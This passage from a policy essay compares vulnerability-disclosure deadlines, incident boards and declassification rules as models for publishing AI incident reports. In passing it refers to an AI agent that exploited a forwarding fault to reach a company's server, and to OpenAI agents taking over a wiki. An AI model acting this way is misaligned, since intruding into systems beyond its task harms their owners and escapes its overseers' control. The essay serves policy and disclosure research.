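On 20 January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including those of the CSRB. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and the dismissed members never published a report on it. If publication depends on the end of an investigation, cancelling the investigation can keep the evidence secret indefinitely. A scheme could guard against this by requiring an early preliminary report and naming another agency to publish the factual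 record if the investigating body closes.

The NTSB has more protection than the CSRB had. Congress created it by statute, and its five members serve fixed five-year terms after Senate confirmation, according to the agency's guidance. This did not stop the White House from removing the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, during the Washington investigation. The remaining members still finished that investigation, whereas the CSRB's members had no chance to finish theirs.

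### Proposals for an AI investigation board

People have suggested an NTSB for software for years. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, was calling for a National Algorithms Safety Board by 2017. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase made a more detailed proposal in a March 2024 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

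CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* summarises a plan for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and anyone could report others voluntarily. An independent agency would investigate the significant ones, look for root causes and make safety recommendations. It would also help policymakers write rules and educate the public about AI safety, so it would evidently publish something. But the explainer sets no date for a preliminary report, a docket or a final report, and does not cover what would happen if an investigation ran late.

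California's recommendations of November 2026 are closer to becoming law, but they would have an existing office, Cal OES, investigate, and only after an emergency shutdown of a model. The press accounts give no date for publishing the findings, and much of the evidence might come from the confidential reports that Cal OES already receives.

Under such a plan, Cal OES could finish an investigation and change its safety guidance without publishing its reasons. Developers would see the new guidance, but outside researchers could not check whether the evidence supported it. The Legislature could prevent this by requiring Cal OES to follow the NTSB in publishing a factual account before the analysis is ready and releasing the evidence, with dangerous details removed, no later than the final report.

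## Release on a fixed deadline: software vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later. Several of the best-known teams publish on a fixed date, even if the maker has not repaired the flaw. The details they hold back, like those of an AI break-in, would let someone repeat an attack.

Researchers call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The maker uses the private period to write a patch, a software update that removes the flaw. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of flaws to makers since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes a finder who keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until nobody is left to tell.

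### Why finders stopped waiting

People who found software flaws used to let the software's maker choose when the flaws were published. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some makers never fixed the flaws.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to makers, had the same trouble. When it set its first deadline, of six months, in August 2010, it had about 120 reported flaws that makers had not fixed, some of them three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* (2010) reported that ZDI thought some makers had grown too comfortable with having no deadline. Google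 had already announced a 60-day limit. A decade earlier, CERT/CC had announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report (CERT/CC, 2000).

Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, says the team regularly discovers that an attacker had already found and used the flaw it was reporting. A nine-month wait for a patch would do little harm if only the finder and the maker knew about the flaw, but it gives such an attacker nine more months to use it. CERT/CC gives another reason for a deadline. In its experience, researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they must publish on their own to force the maker to act, and what they publish may include a working attack.

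### The deadlines now in force

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline for publication, whether or not a patch exists. The period typically starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the software's maker, so the maker can't delay publication by ignoring its email. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw, and will wait longer if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help.

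The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) now gives software makers 120 days to fix a vulnerability. If a maker has neither a patch nor a reasonable explanation by then, ZDI's *Disclosure Policy* provides for a limited advisory that tells users how to protect themselves. ZDI also plans to publish a summary of its correspondence with the maker, so readers can judge who caused the delay. ZDI alone decides whether to extend the deadline, and it rarely does.

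When a patch doesn't work, ZDI sets a new and usually shorter deadline. The maker gets 30 days if the flaw is critical and attacks are under way or imminent, 60 days if the flaw is serious but the patch offers some protection, and 90 days otherwise. AI developers would need a similar rule, because a change to a model may make a behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

Under Google Project Zero's 90+30 policy, the maker of a flawed product has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users have time to install the patch. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been testing an early notice, published about a week after it reports a flaw, that gives the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out.

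Suppose the forwarding fault in the parcel case lies in a product that many companies use, and Project Zero reports it to the product's maker on 10 March. The early notice appears around 17 March, and the 90 days end on 8 June. The publication date for the details then depends on what the maker does:

| What the maker does | Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on 26 April (day 47) | 26 May (day 77) |
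| Releases a patch on 1 June (day 83) | 1 July (day 113) |
| Promises a patch within 14 days of the deadline and releases it on 18 June (day 100) | 8 July (day 120) |
| Has no patch by 8 June and none due within 14 days | 8 June (day 90) |
| Refuses to fix the flaw | When it refuses |

If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero gives the maker seven days instead of 90. An AI agent has already used this one to reach a real company's server, so the shorter period would arguably apply. If the maker hadn't released a patch by 17 March, Project Zero would publish the details that day, unless the maker could deliver a patch within a three-day grace period. If the maker released a patch on 15 March, Project Zero would wait until 14 April to publish.

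The rule in the last row of the table would be worth copying. If a maker says a report describes no real security problem, Project Zero accepts this and publishes the report, since an ordinary bug doesn't need to be kept secret. A company that denies there is a problem therefore gives up its claim to confidentiality. OpenAI said its agents' takeover of the German wiki was not a security incident, yet did not disclose it.

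### Why Project Zero added an early notice

The early notice addresses a delay that the 90-day deadline does not cover. A chip company may finish a patch on time, but phone manufacturers must build it into their own updates before it protects anyone (Willis, 2025). The notice, which Willis calls "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", lets those manufacturers know that a patch is coming and lets outsiders measure how long it takes to reach users.

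He admits that it may bring unwelcome attention to makers whose flaws nobody else can fix. But Project Zero clearly thinks it is safe to publish a maker's name, a product and two dates while the flaw is still unfixed. This supports publishing the notice of an AI incident early, although such a notice gives an attacker slightly more information than a product name does.

Project Zero is wary of substituting confidential sharing for publication. It generally refuses to share its reports with third parties that a flaw affects, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. CERT/CC shares reports before publication with trusted experts, other vendors and operators of critical infrastructure. If SAFE circulated technical detail to all its members, it would run a greater risk of leaks than either organization.

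### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Makers mostly meet Project Zero's deadlines. The team introduced a 14-day grace period in February 2015. Of the flaws it reported between then and July 2025, 1,927 had been fixed or were still open. Makers fixed 1,629 of these within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60, or about 3%, with no patch available.

Repairs have also become faster. Schoen (2022) calculated that makers took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days to fix those reported in 2021. From 2019 to 2021, Linux developers averaged 25 days and Microsoft averaged 83. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the drop may reflect differences in which products the team examined each year.

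These figures can't show what would have happened without a deadline. Willis says some fixes took more than six months around the time Project Zero started in 2014, but he gives no average to compare with the later ones. Google (2015) reported that makers had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, but that count excluded flaws that were still unfixed. ZDI also says that shortening its deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce repair times, but *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches* (Gorenc, 2022) gives no figures for the effect.

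Some of the improvement may also have come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero understands that some makers handle its reports before those without a deadline. The same could happen inside an AI company. OpenAI's safety teams, for example, have a reason to finish minor investigations first, because only the largest have no deadline.

### A model of the best waiting period

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models a public body that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a software maker that then chooses when to release a patch. The maker pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm that attacks do to users, so left alone it typically patches later than is best for society. A shorter secret period makes delay more expensive for the maker, because attacks increase once the flaw is public.

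As an invented example, suppose that writing a patch in *t* days costs the maker $14.4 million divided by *t*, because rushed work costs more. Each day without a patch costs users $10,000 while the flaw is secret and $100,000 once it is public. The maker loses a tenth of those sums through angry customers, or $1,000 a day before publication and $10,000 a day after. But taking one more day to write the patch saves the maker about $16,000 on day 30, $4,000 on day 60 and $1,000 on day 120.

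- With no deadline, the maker waits until day 120, when another day would save no more than it costs.
- With a 60-day deadline, it releases the patch on day 60. Another day would save $4,000 but cost $10,000.
- With a 30-day deadline, it misses the date and patches on day 38, leaving users exposed to a public flaw for eight days.

If users' losses count in full, the best date for the patch is also about day 38, and a 38-day deadline would deliver it then with no public exposure. A longer deadline wastes time, and a shorter one exposes users without improving the patch date. Nobody knows the real costs this precisely, which may be why sensible organisations have chosen deadlines from 45 to 120 days.

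Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving the maker longer does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves before the patch arrives, for example by switching off a feature, the public body can set a shorter deadline. But this can leave society worse off, because users who can't protect themselves suffer more attacks.

An overlapping group, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), ran the empirical test in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws, to see how quickly makers patched public flaws and those still secret. Disclosure increased the likelihood of a patch by 137%, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that keep their code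 private.

The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), estimated that disclosure made a maker that hadn't yet patched nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Because this measures the chance at each moment, it does not mean that patches arrived in less than half the time. The data date from the early 2000s, when many makers had no routine for handling reports, and a deadline might achieve less with a company that already has a good one. Researchers also did not choose at random which flaws became public early, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

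A later industry study was less encouraging. Kenna Security, which sells tools for managing flaws, and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to the press release carried by TMCnet (2020), publishing a working attack before a patch existed did not make companies fix the flaw more urgently.

The two results are compatible, because Arora and colleagues studied the publication of flaws, while Kenna studied the publication of working attacks. Once customers know that a product has a flaw, releasing the attack may put little extra pressure on the maker. A deadline also has much of its effect before publication, because the maker hurries to fix the flaw in time. For AI incidents, this suggests that a firm date for releasing the notice and the factual account would provide most of the pressure, even if the technical detail stayed secret for longer.

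### The users who have not updated

Publication on a deadline can put users at risk. On 11 January 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft had planned to release the patch. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's security centre, publicly criticised Google's tactics. His criticism was fair, because waiting two more days would have done almost no harm. Google's Project Zero introduced its 14-day grace period the following month.

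Google has made few other exceptions. By its own count, it extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several manufacturers' processors that became public after 216 days.

Project Zero argues that attackers gain little when it publishes the few flaws that software makers fail to fix by the deadline. Its reports usually describe one link in a chain of flaws, and building a reliable attack from that link takes considerable skill. Anyone with that skill could probably find another way in. The makers also usually release a patch soon after missing the deadline, so users are exposed only briefly.

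A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program and work backwards from the change. Open-source software is especially vulnerable to this, since the repaired code may appear in public before users can install it. Schoen found that developers of three open-source browser projects took an average of about nine days to publish a repair and another 37 to ship it to users. For WebKit, which runs Apple's Safari browser, attackers could read the repair for an average of 61 days before users could install it.

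Project Zero argues that attackers will take the time to study a patch but most defenders don't have time to, so withholding the details mainly keeps defenders uninformed. This weakens the case for long secrecy after a patch. But a hospital's IT staff may need weeks to test and install an update, and a published attack makes those weeks more dangerous. The 30-day wait is a compromise between informing defenders and giving them time to install the patch.

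Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after the release of its patch fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. The 2023 figure also predates the AI tools now changing the debate.

### The argument over 90 days in 2026

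AI tools now help people find flaws and turn patches into attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports a security expert's warning that turning a patch into an attack can take 30 minutes. It also describes two Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, that could give an ordinary user administrator access and became known before patches were widely available.

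In one of the year's cases, an agreed embargo failed within hours because outsiders independently discovered the same class of flaw and published it, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. No Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The expert, Anand, concludes that makers should treat critical reports as emergencies and that finders should stop waiting 90 days before disclosing flaws.

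Project Zero's defence of deadlines also looks weaker now. Its argument that publishing a flaw gives attackers little help depends on attackers needing skill to turn a report into an attack. If an AI tool supplies that skill, the 3% of flaws published without a patch are more dangerous than they used to be.

But AI also finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Mandiant's tool found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during a single incident investigation, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. If a finder reported 100 flaws to one small project on the same day, all 100 deadlines would expire together. With shorter deadlines, more of those flaws would become public before they were patched, and attackers could use AI to exploit them.

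Fast rediscovery is a reason to shorten the disclosure period and high volume is a reason to lengthen it, so no single period suits both conditions. It would make more sense to keep the standard period and shorten it for flaws that someone else has already found, much as Project Zero does for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

The published deadlines have hardly changed so far. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, kept its 120-day deadline when it revised its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* in March 2026. That was before the most heated part of the debate, so it is weak evidence of how the company would decide now. But in August OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model text from an open-source security foundation, still set a maximum of 90 days, and in September ZDI still allowed 120.

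### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat other companies' flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic have both become finders, because their models discover flaws in other people's software. Their rules for publishing those flaws differ sharply.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, updated on 6 March 2026, largely follows Project Zero. Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. It then generally waits 45 days after the patch before publishing the full technical details, 15 days longer than Project Zero. Software makers can get 14 more days if they are making progress. The target for critical flaws under attack is seven days, which can be extended by another seven.

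Anthropic also addresses the volume of reports. A human researcher confirms each finding, and Anthropic tries to agree with maintainers on a pace they can sustain before sending them a large number. This is considerate towards volunteers who maintain free software, but it means a flaw can wait at Anthropic before any deadline starts, and the policy sets no limit on that wait.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict deadline for publishing a vulnerability. Under the policy, OpenAI usually publishes only with the software maker's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maker is unreachable or not acting diligently, if the law requires it, or if disclosure is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. These grounds are broad enough to justify publication in almost any hard case, but OpenAI is obliged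 to publish only when the law requires it.

OpenAI's policy is close to the arrangement that Google's researchers gave up after a decade of slow repairs. OpenAI may get better results because software makers will take a report from a famous AI company seriously, but they can't be sure that delay will have consequences. Anthropic's policy is better for that reason, although Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust its deadlines.

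Both policies cover other companies' software, so neither sets a date for publishing a report on an incident caused by the company's own model. In the parcel case, the maker of the download service would have 90 days to repair the forwarding fault under Anthropic's rules, but there would be no deadline for explaining why the agent went looking for the fault.

### Adapting the method to AI flaws

Researchers have tried for several years to create a similar system for faults in AI models. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope, which includes biased decisions as well as security holes.

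Deciding what to report is difficult because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A developer learns almost nothing from one spam message that gets through a filter, but a simple recipe for getting any spam through is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues therefore want an adjudication process to decide which reports describe real flaws, based on the developer's documented purpose for the model. This might be sensible, but a 90-day period that starts only after adjudication could begin months after the report, so the period should start when the developer receives the report.

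In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would send it a standard report, including how often the model misbehaves when given the relevant prompts. The center would pass the report to every company that might be affected. For sensitive flaws, it would also set a period before public disclosure and handle requests to extend it. The June 2026 FLARE-AI proposal, which separates sharing a report from publishing it, would fit this plan well.

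The center would be especially useful for what Longpre and Appel call transferable flaws, which appear in several companies' models. If a prompt defeats the safeguards of five models and one developer blocks it, publishing it would help attackers use it against the other four. But waiting for all five to block it would let the slowest developer determine the publication date. The center could publish a notice early and set one outer limit for everyone, though the summary doesn't give a number of days. The limit would probably have to be longer than usual, since Project Zero waited 216 days to disclose Spectre and Meltdown.

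*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) calls such adaptations "doomed to fail". Outsiders can usually inspect the software behind an ordinary flaw, but AI developers often keep their models and data secret, so someone trying to reproduce an AI flaw may need access that the developer won't grant. The same attack may also work on many models, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for fixing the flaw. The paper recommends that an independent third party oversee the reporting of AI security incidents and advise those affected.

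They identify real obstacles, but "doomed" is too strong for a publication deadline. An outsider who can't reproduce a flaw can still publish that it exists, when the developer learned of it and what the developer says it has done. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle to publishing technical detail and checking whether a repair works. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of an online model can't see which version they are using and can't reproduce the problem after a repair. The third party would therefore have to collect its evidence early.

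A more basic difference is who holds the information. Project Zero's deadline works because Google already has the details and can publish them whether or not the maker agrees. When an AI agent breaks into a company, the agent's developer usually holds both the evidence and the power to publish it. A 90-day promise, such as the last step in SAFE's draft, then depends on the developer choosing to keep it.

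A confidential report to a regulator could supply the missing pressure on the developer to publish, because the regulator would also have a copy. The European AI Office, for example, could set a deadline counted from the day it receives the report, and publish the factual account itself if the developer had not done so by then. It would need a law that lets it publish over the developer's objection, and a report detailed enough to be worth publishing.

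## Release after decades: declassification of government secrets

When a US official classifies a document, restricting it to people with a security clearance, the official must also say when the secrecy will end. President Obama set the current rules in Executive Order 13526, signed in December 2009. No later president appears to have replaced the order. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, still described it as the governing text in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), and the panel that hears appeals under the order was still reviewing documents in September 2026.

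The order's time limits are far longer than the 45 to 120 days that software makers get to fix a flaw. But governments, unlike most software researchers, have had to deal with information that stays dangerous for a lifetime.

### The schedule

Under *Executive Order 13526* (ISOO, 2009), the official chooses a release date or event that matches how long the information will be sensitive. An official who can't name one marks the document for release after 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. The table traces a memo written on 3 March 2026.

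| Stage | When the memo loses its classification | What can stay secret for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual default | 3 March 2036 | Information that an official judges will be sensitive for up to 25 years |
| 25 years | 31 December 2051 | Specific information in nine exempt groups |
| 50 years | 31 December 2076 | Identities of human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and, in extraordinary cases, other specific information |
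| 75 years | 31 December 2101 | Only specific information that the appeals panel approves |

Release becomes automatic after 25 years, "whether or not the records have been reviewed", but only for records of permanent historical value. Agencies destroy most other records on a fixed schedule, and those that are secret can stay secret until they are destroyed.

The test for keeping information secret becomes stricter as the information ages. To classify it in the first place, an official needs only a reasonable expectation that disclosure would damage national security. At 25 years, the agency must show that release would "clearly and demonstrably" reveal something in an exempt group, and several of those groups cover only things still in use. War plans must remain in effect, and weaknesses in a system must be "current vulnerabilities". If the forwarding fault in the parcel case had disappeared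 from every company's systems, the exemption for vulnerabilities would no longer cover it.

Officials also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to spare an agency embarrassment. OpenAI's framework and the SAFE draft allow companies to withhold details for legal reasons, and a similar ban would narrow those exceptions.

Few people choose an end date themselves. ISOO counted 1,661 officials with the authority to make original classification decisions in the 2024 fiscal year. Everyone else copies the markings from an earlier document or a written guide, and a document with several sources takes the longest period among them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 article by Lauren Harper, gives 58,501 original decisions and 49 million copied ones for 2017, the last year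 with figures. That is more than 800 copied decisions for each original, so one overcautious date can end up on many documents. ISOO also examined nine of the guides in 2024 and found fault with eight, including one that did not properly specify when the secrecy would end.

### How an agency claims an exemption

An agency that wants to keep information classified for more than 25 years must apply at least a year before the deadline. It must describe the information, explain why it must stay secret, and propose a new date or "a specific and independently verifiable event" for its release. Requiring a verifiable event would suit rules that keep AI incident reports confidential until a problem is fixed, because outsiders often can't verify the fix.

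The application goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House. The panel can refuse the exemption or set an earlier date. The agency can then appeal to the president, and the information stays secret until the president decides. Agencies can also ask to exempt a whole series of files, normally for no more than 50 years from their creation.

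ISOO publishes a list of the exemptions each agency holds, and agencies may not use any others. The public can therefore see which kinds of information an agency may withhold, without seeing the information itself.

The panel consists of government bodies with secrets of their own, so it isn't independent in the way a court is, but it does overrule agencies. It also hears appeals from members of the public whose requests an agency has refused, and in roughly 70% of the documents it decided in its first two decades, it released more than the agency had. That figure covers only refusals that someone thought worth appealing, so it doesn't mean that agencies are wrong about 70% of their secrets. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that the 2009 order strengthened the panel by ending a veto that the intelligence agencies had held since 2003.

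Government employees who think a secret is improperly classified can also appeal to the panel, and the order protects them from retribution. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company's own leaders decide the final appeal.

Exceptions to release deadlines have tended to accumulate. David (2013, *The American Archivist*) compared successive orders and found that each kept the 25-year rule, while the grounds for further delay grew from three to seven. A release date for AI incident reports is likely to face similar pressure for more exceptions at each revision.

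### Nuclear weapons data, which has no release date

The order's schedule does not apply to the most dangerous nuclear information. Congress created a separate category for it, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act of the same name governs it today. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of their fuel, and the use of that fuel to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it classified. It has no automatic release date and stays secret until the Department of Energy decides that publication would carry no undue risk. A related category, "Formerly Restricted Data", covers military matters such as the size of the stockpile and the location of the weapons. Despite the name, this information is still secret, and it has no automatic release date either.

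This makes sense because waiting 25 years, or 75, would not make a bomb design safe to publish. A design that worked in 1950 would still work today, and better machine tools and computers may have made it easier to build.

Governments have disclosed a good deal of secret information that had no set release date. In 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the United States had never announced. But the disclosure was her choice, and a less open secretary could have kept the tests secret.

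In 1995 President Clinton ordered the first automatic release of records at 25 years, and agencies hurried to declassify old files before the deadline. Some of the boxes they opened to researchers contained nuclear data, legally called Restricted Data, that nobody had noticed among the ordinary papers. Congress responded in 1998 and 1999 with the Kyl-Lott amendment, which requires a page-by-page search for such data unless a set of files is highly unlikely to contain any. Congress also extended the checks to records that were already open to the public. Federal regulations reprinted by the trade-rules website CustomsMobile still stop records from moving towards release until someone verifies that this check has taken place.

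By 2006, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, the Energy Department had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640, or about one in 30,000. The work cost $22 million, about $3,300 for each page withdrawn. Many of these pages dealt with the numbers and locations of weapons decades earlier, which would not help anyone build a warhead. The expense would be well worth it for pages that described how to build one.

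Exempting a subject can keep information about a lasting hazard secret while most other secrets are released on schedule, but it has two drawbacks. The exemption tends to be too broad, as it was when the same rule covered warhead designs and the addresses of old storage sites. Someone also has to search every neighbouring file for exempt passages, so even a narrow exemption can delay the release of unrelated papers. Diplomatic historians, for example, waited for records because the same box might have contained a nuclear detail.

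Permanent secrecy also can't stop others from working out the same information. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to block an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Some details of AI incidents may also stay dangerous forever. A scheme could exempt them from release by subject, but the exemption should name the dangerous method. A rule that kept "anything about biology" secret would repeat the mistake made with the storage sites.

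### The queue

Clinton's order gave agencies five years to review their old files. He and President George W. Bush then extended the deadline, eventually to the end of 2006. According to ISOO's *2005 Declassification Report* (2005), agencies reviewed 44 million pages in the 2004 fiscal year and had about 155 million left. At that pace they would need another three and a half years, and would finish more than a year after the deadline.

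A second backlog formed at the National Archives, where about 400 million pages at least 25 years old were waiting for further processing. Obama's order created the National Declassification Center to clear them by December 2013. FAS's *An Update from the National Declassification Center* reported that the center had finished less than 5% after 18 months. Federal News Network later reported that it had finished 51 million pages and was processing 5 million a month, up from 1 million in 2011. Even at the faster pace, the remaining pages would have taken nearly six years.

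The center caught up partly by changing how it checked pages. By August 2013, reviewers had put 278 million pages through a quality check and had 79 million to go, according to infoDOCKET's *New from NARA National Declassification Center Issues Seventh Report* (2013). They used what the National Archives called risk management and "expedited processes". Pages that passed this check were not necessarily available to the public. In *NARA and Declassification* (2026), the National Archives warns that some records on its latest release list may still need further review under the Freedom of Information Act.

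Most of the pages in the queue were harmless. The center released 92% of the first 18 million it finished, so reviewers read about 12 pages for each one they withheld. The rate was lower across the government, where agencies reviewed 87.2 million pages in the 2015 fiscal year and declassified 36.8 million, or 42%, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). The two rates cover different files at different stages, and the agencies often withheld a page because another agency hadn't yet reviewed it.

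These referrals are one of the slowest parts of the process. The National Archives generally can't declassify another agency's secrets, so it sends the file back to that agency, which may send parts of it on to several more. Harper calls this loop the main bottleneck. Obama's order has a good remedy for part of the delay. When the center refers a passage during automatic declassification, the other agency must answer within one year or its secrets in that record lose their protection. The order sets no deadline for referrals that follow a request from the public. An AI regulator could adopt the stricter rule, so that a developer that didn't respond to a draft report within 30 days would lose its chance to object.

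Staffing explains some of the delay. According to ISOO, the government had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification in 2024, including 390 on automatic declassification and 539 on freedom of information requests. To match the page count of 2015, each of the 483 people on automatic, systematic and ad hoc review would have to read more than 700 pages every working day.

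Nobody knows what the whole system costs. ISOO finds the agencies' figures too erratic to support firm conclusions. The agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO can't tell whether spending changed or only the accounting did. Harper wants agencies to calculate what classification costs them and spend a sum equal to 10% of that on declassification. A scheme for AI incidents could apply the same idea on a small scale by charging developers a fee for each year they keep a report closed.

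### The Kennedy assassination records

The records on President Kennedy's assassination are the best test of whether staffing is the whole problem, because agencies had a firm deadline and years to prepare for it. In October 1992 Congress ordered the government to gather every record on the 1963 killing and publish them within 25 years. After that, only the president could hold a record back, by certifying that its release would do identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest. An independent board spent four years reviewing the files and released most of them. The collection grew to about five million pages, and only a small part of the text was still hidden by 2017.

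The deadline for releasing the Kennedy assassination records fell on 26 October 2017. The government released 2,891 records that day, but the CIA, the FBI and other agencies had asked for more time on thousands of others. President Trump wrote that he had "no choice" but to accept the redactions, and gave the agencies 180 days. In April 2018 he extended that to October 2021. President Biden postponed the release again, citing pandemic delays. He released more than 13,000 records in December 2022, and in 2023 approved plans to lift the remaining redactions after later events, such as the death of a person named in a record.

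Trump ordered a full release soon after he returned to office, and on 18 March 2025 the National Archives began posting the remaining classified records, almost seven and a half years after the deadline. Historians learned more about the CIA's methods in the 1960s, including how many of its officers posed as diplomats. They found nothing that overturned the official conclusion that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy.

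The agencies had 25 years to prepare, and by the end they were arguing over only a few thousand documents, so a lack of reviewers can't account for this delay. They could leave the hard decisions until the last week because they expected the president to grant an extension, and two presidents did. Each extension ended on a stated date, but Congress had not limited their number. When a president refused to wait any longer, the files came out within two months.

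The deadline still made the agencies explain their redactions to the president, and most of the collection was public long before 2017. But it depended on the agencies handing over everything they had. In February 2025 the FBI said a new search had found about 2,400 records that it had not previously recognised as connected with the assassination. An AI developer could similarly overlook records connected with an incident.

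The records of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 2001, followed a similar course. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, wanted the government to release a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence presidents received about al-Qaeda before the attacks. The board explains in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) that it asked for the summary because reviewing every underlying briefing would have involved many sensitive records at several agencies. It appealed to the panel in 2022. The panel was still reviewing the summary on 1 September 2026, but the summary was public by 11 September.

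According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026), the National Security Council directed the panel to act after the board wrote to the president in June. The summary is seven thousand words long and can be read in an afternoon, so it spent most of those four years waiting for someone senior to make it a priority. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board attributes the delay to a system that needs more money and newer technology. The board had seen the CIA demonstrate software that speeds up review, and other researchers were testing AI for the same purpose. Such tools would shorten the reading but would help less when nobody wants to make the decision.

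### The case for reading every page

The Kennedy release gives supporters of careful review a strong example. The files posted in March 2025 contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, many of them former congressional staff who were still alive. The White House had to offer them credit monitoring. A reviewer reading page by page would probably have caught the numbers, and nobody could withdraw the files once people had downloaded them.

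Releasing other secrets could do much more harm. In July 2026 Trump said that one of his appointees, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools, damage relations with other countries and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Of these secrets, hacking tools are most like the technical details of an AI incident. Reviewers also get little credit for preventing harm, such as the death of a source, because the press doesn't cover harm that was avoided.

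This is a good argument for checking documents before release, but a weak one for taking decades to do it. Protecting the Social Security numbers required a few weeks of privacy checks, which agencies had not done during the seven years of postponements before 2025. Page-by-page review also protects people only if agencies have enough reviewers to read the pages properly, and a reviewer who must get through 700 pages a day will miss things.

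The dangerous parts could be protected with less work by following the order's rules for marking secrets. Officials must mark which portions of a document are secret, and if only a small portion is, they should put it in a separate annex whenever practicable. The developer in the parcel case could do this when it writes its report, putting the form of the forwarded request and the agent's commands in an annex of two or three pages. A reviewer would then check the main text for names and stray technical detail, which might take a day, and review the annex on its own date.

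Dangerous passages are much harder to separate out of raw logs, because they can be anywhere in them. OpenAI needed people to review its old logs even with AI flagging suspicious passages. A law requiring whole logs to be published after ten years would have to fund that review in advance, or the logs would end up in a backlog like the one at the National Archives.

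## Release by statute after days or years: police recordings, infrastructure data and central bank loans

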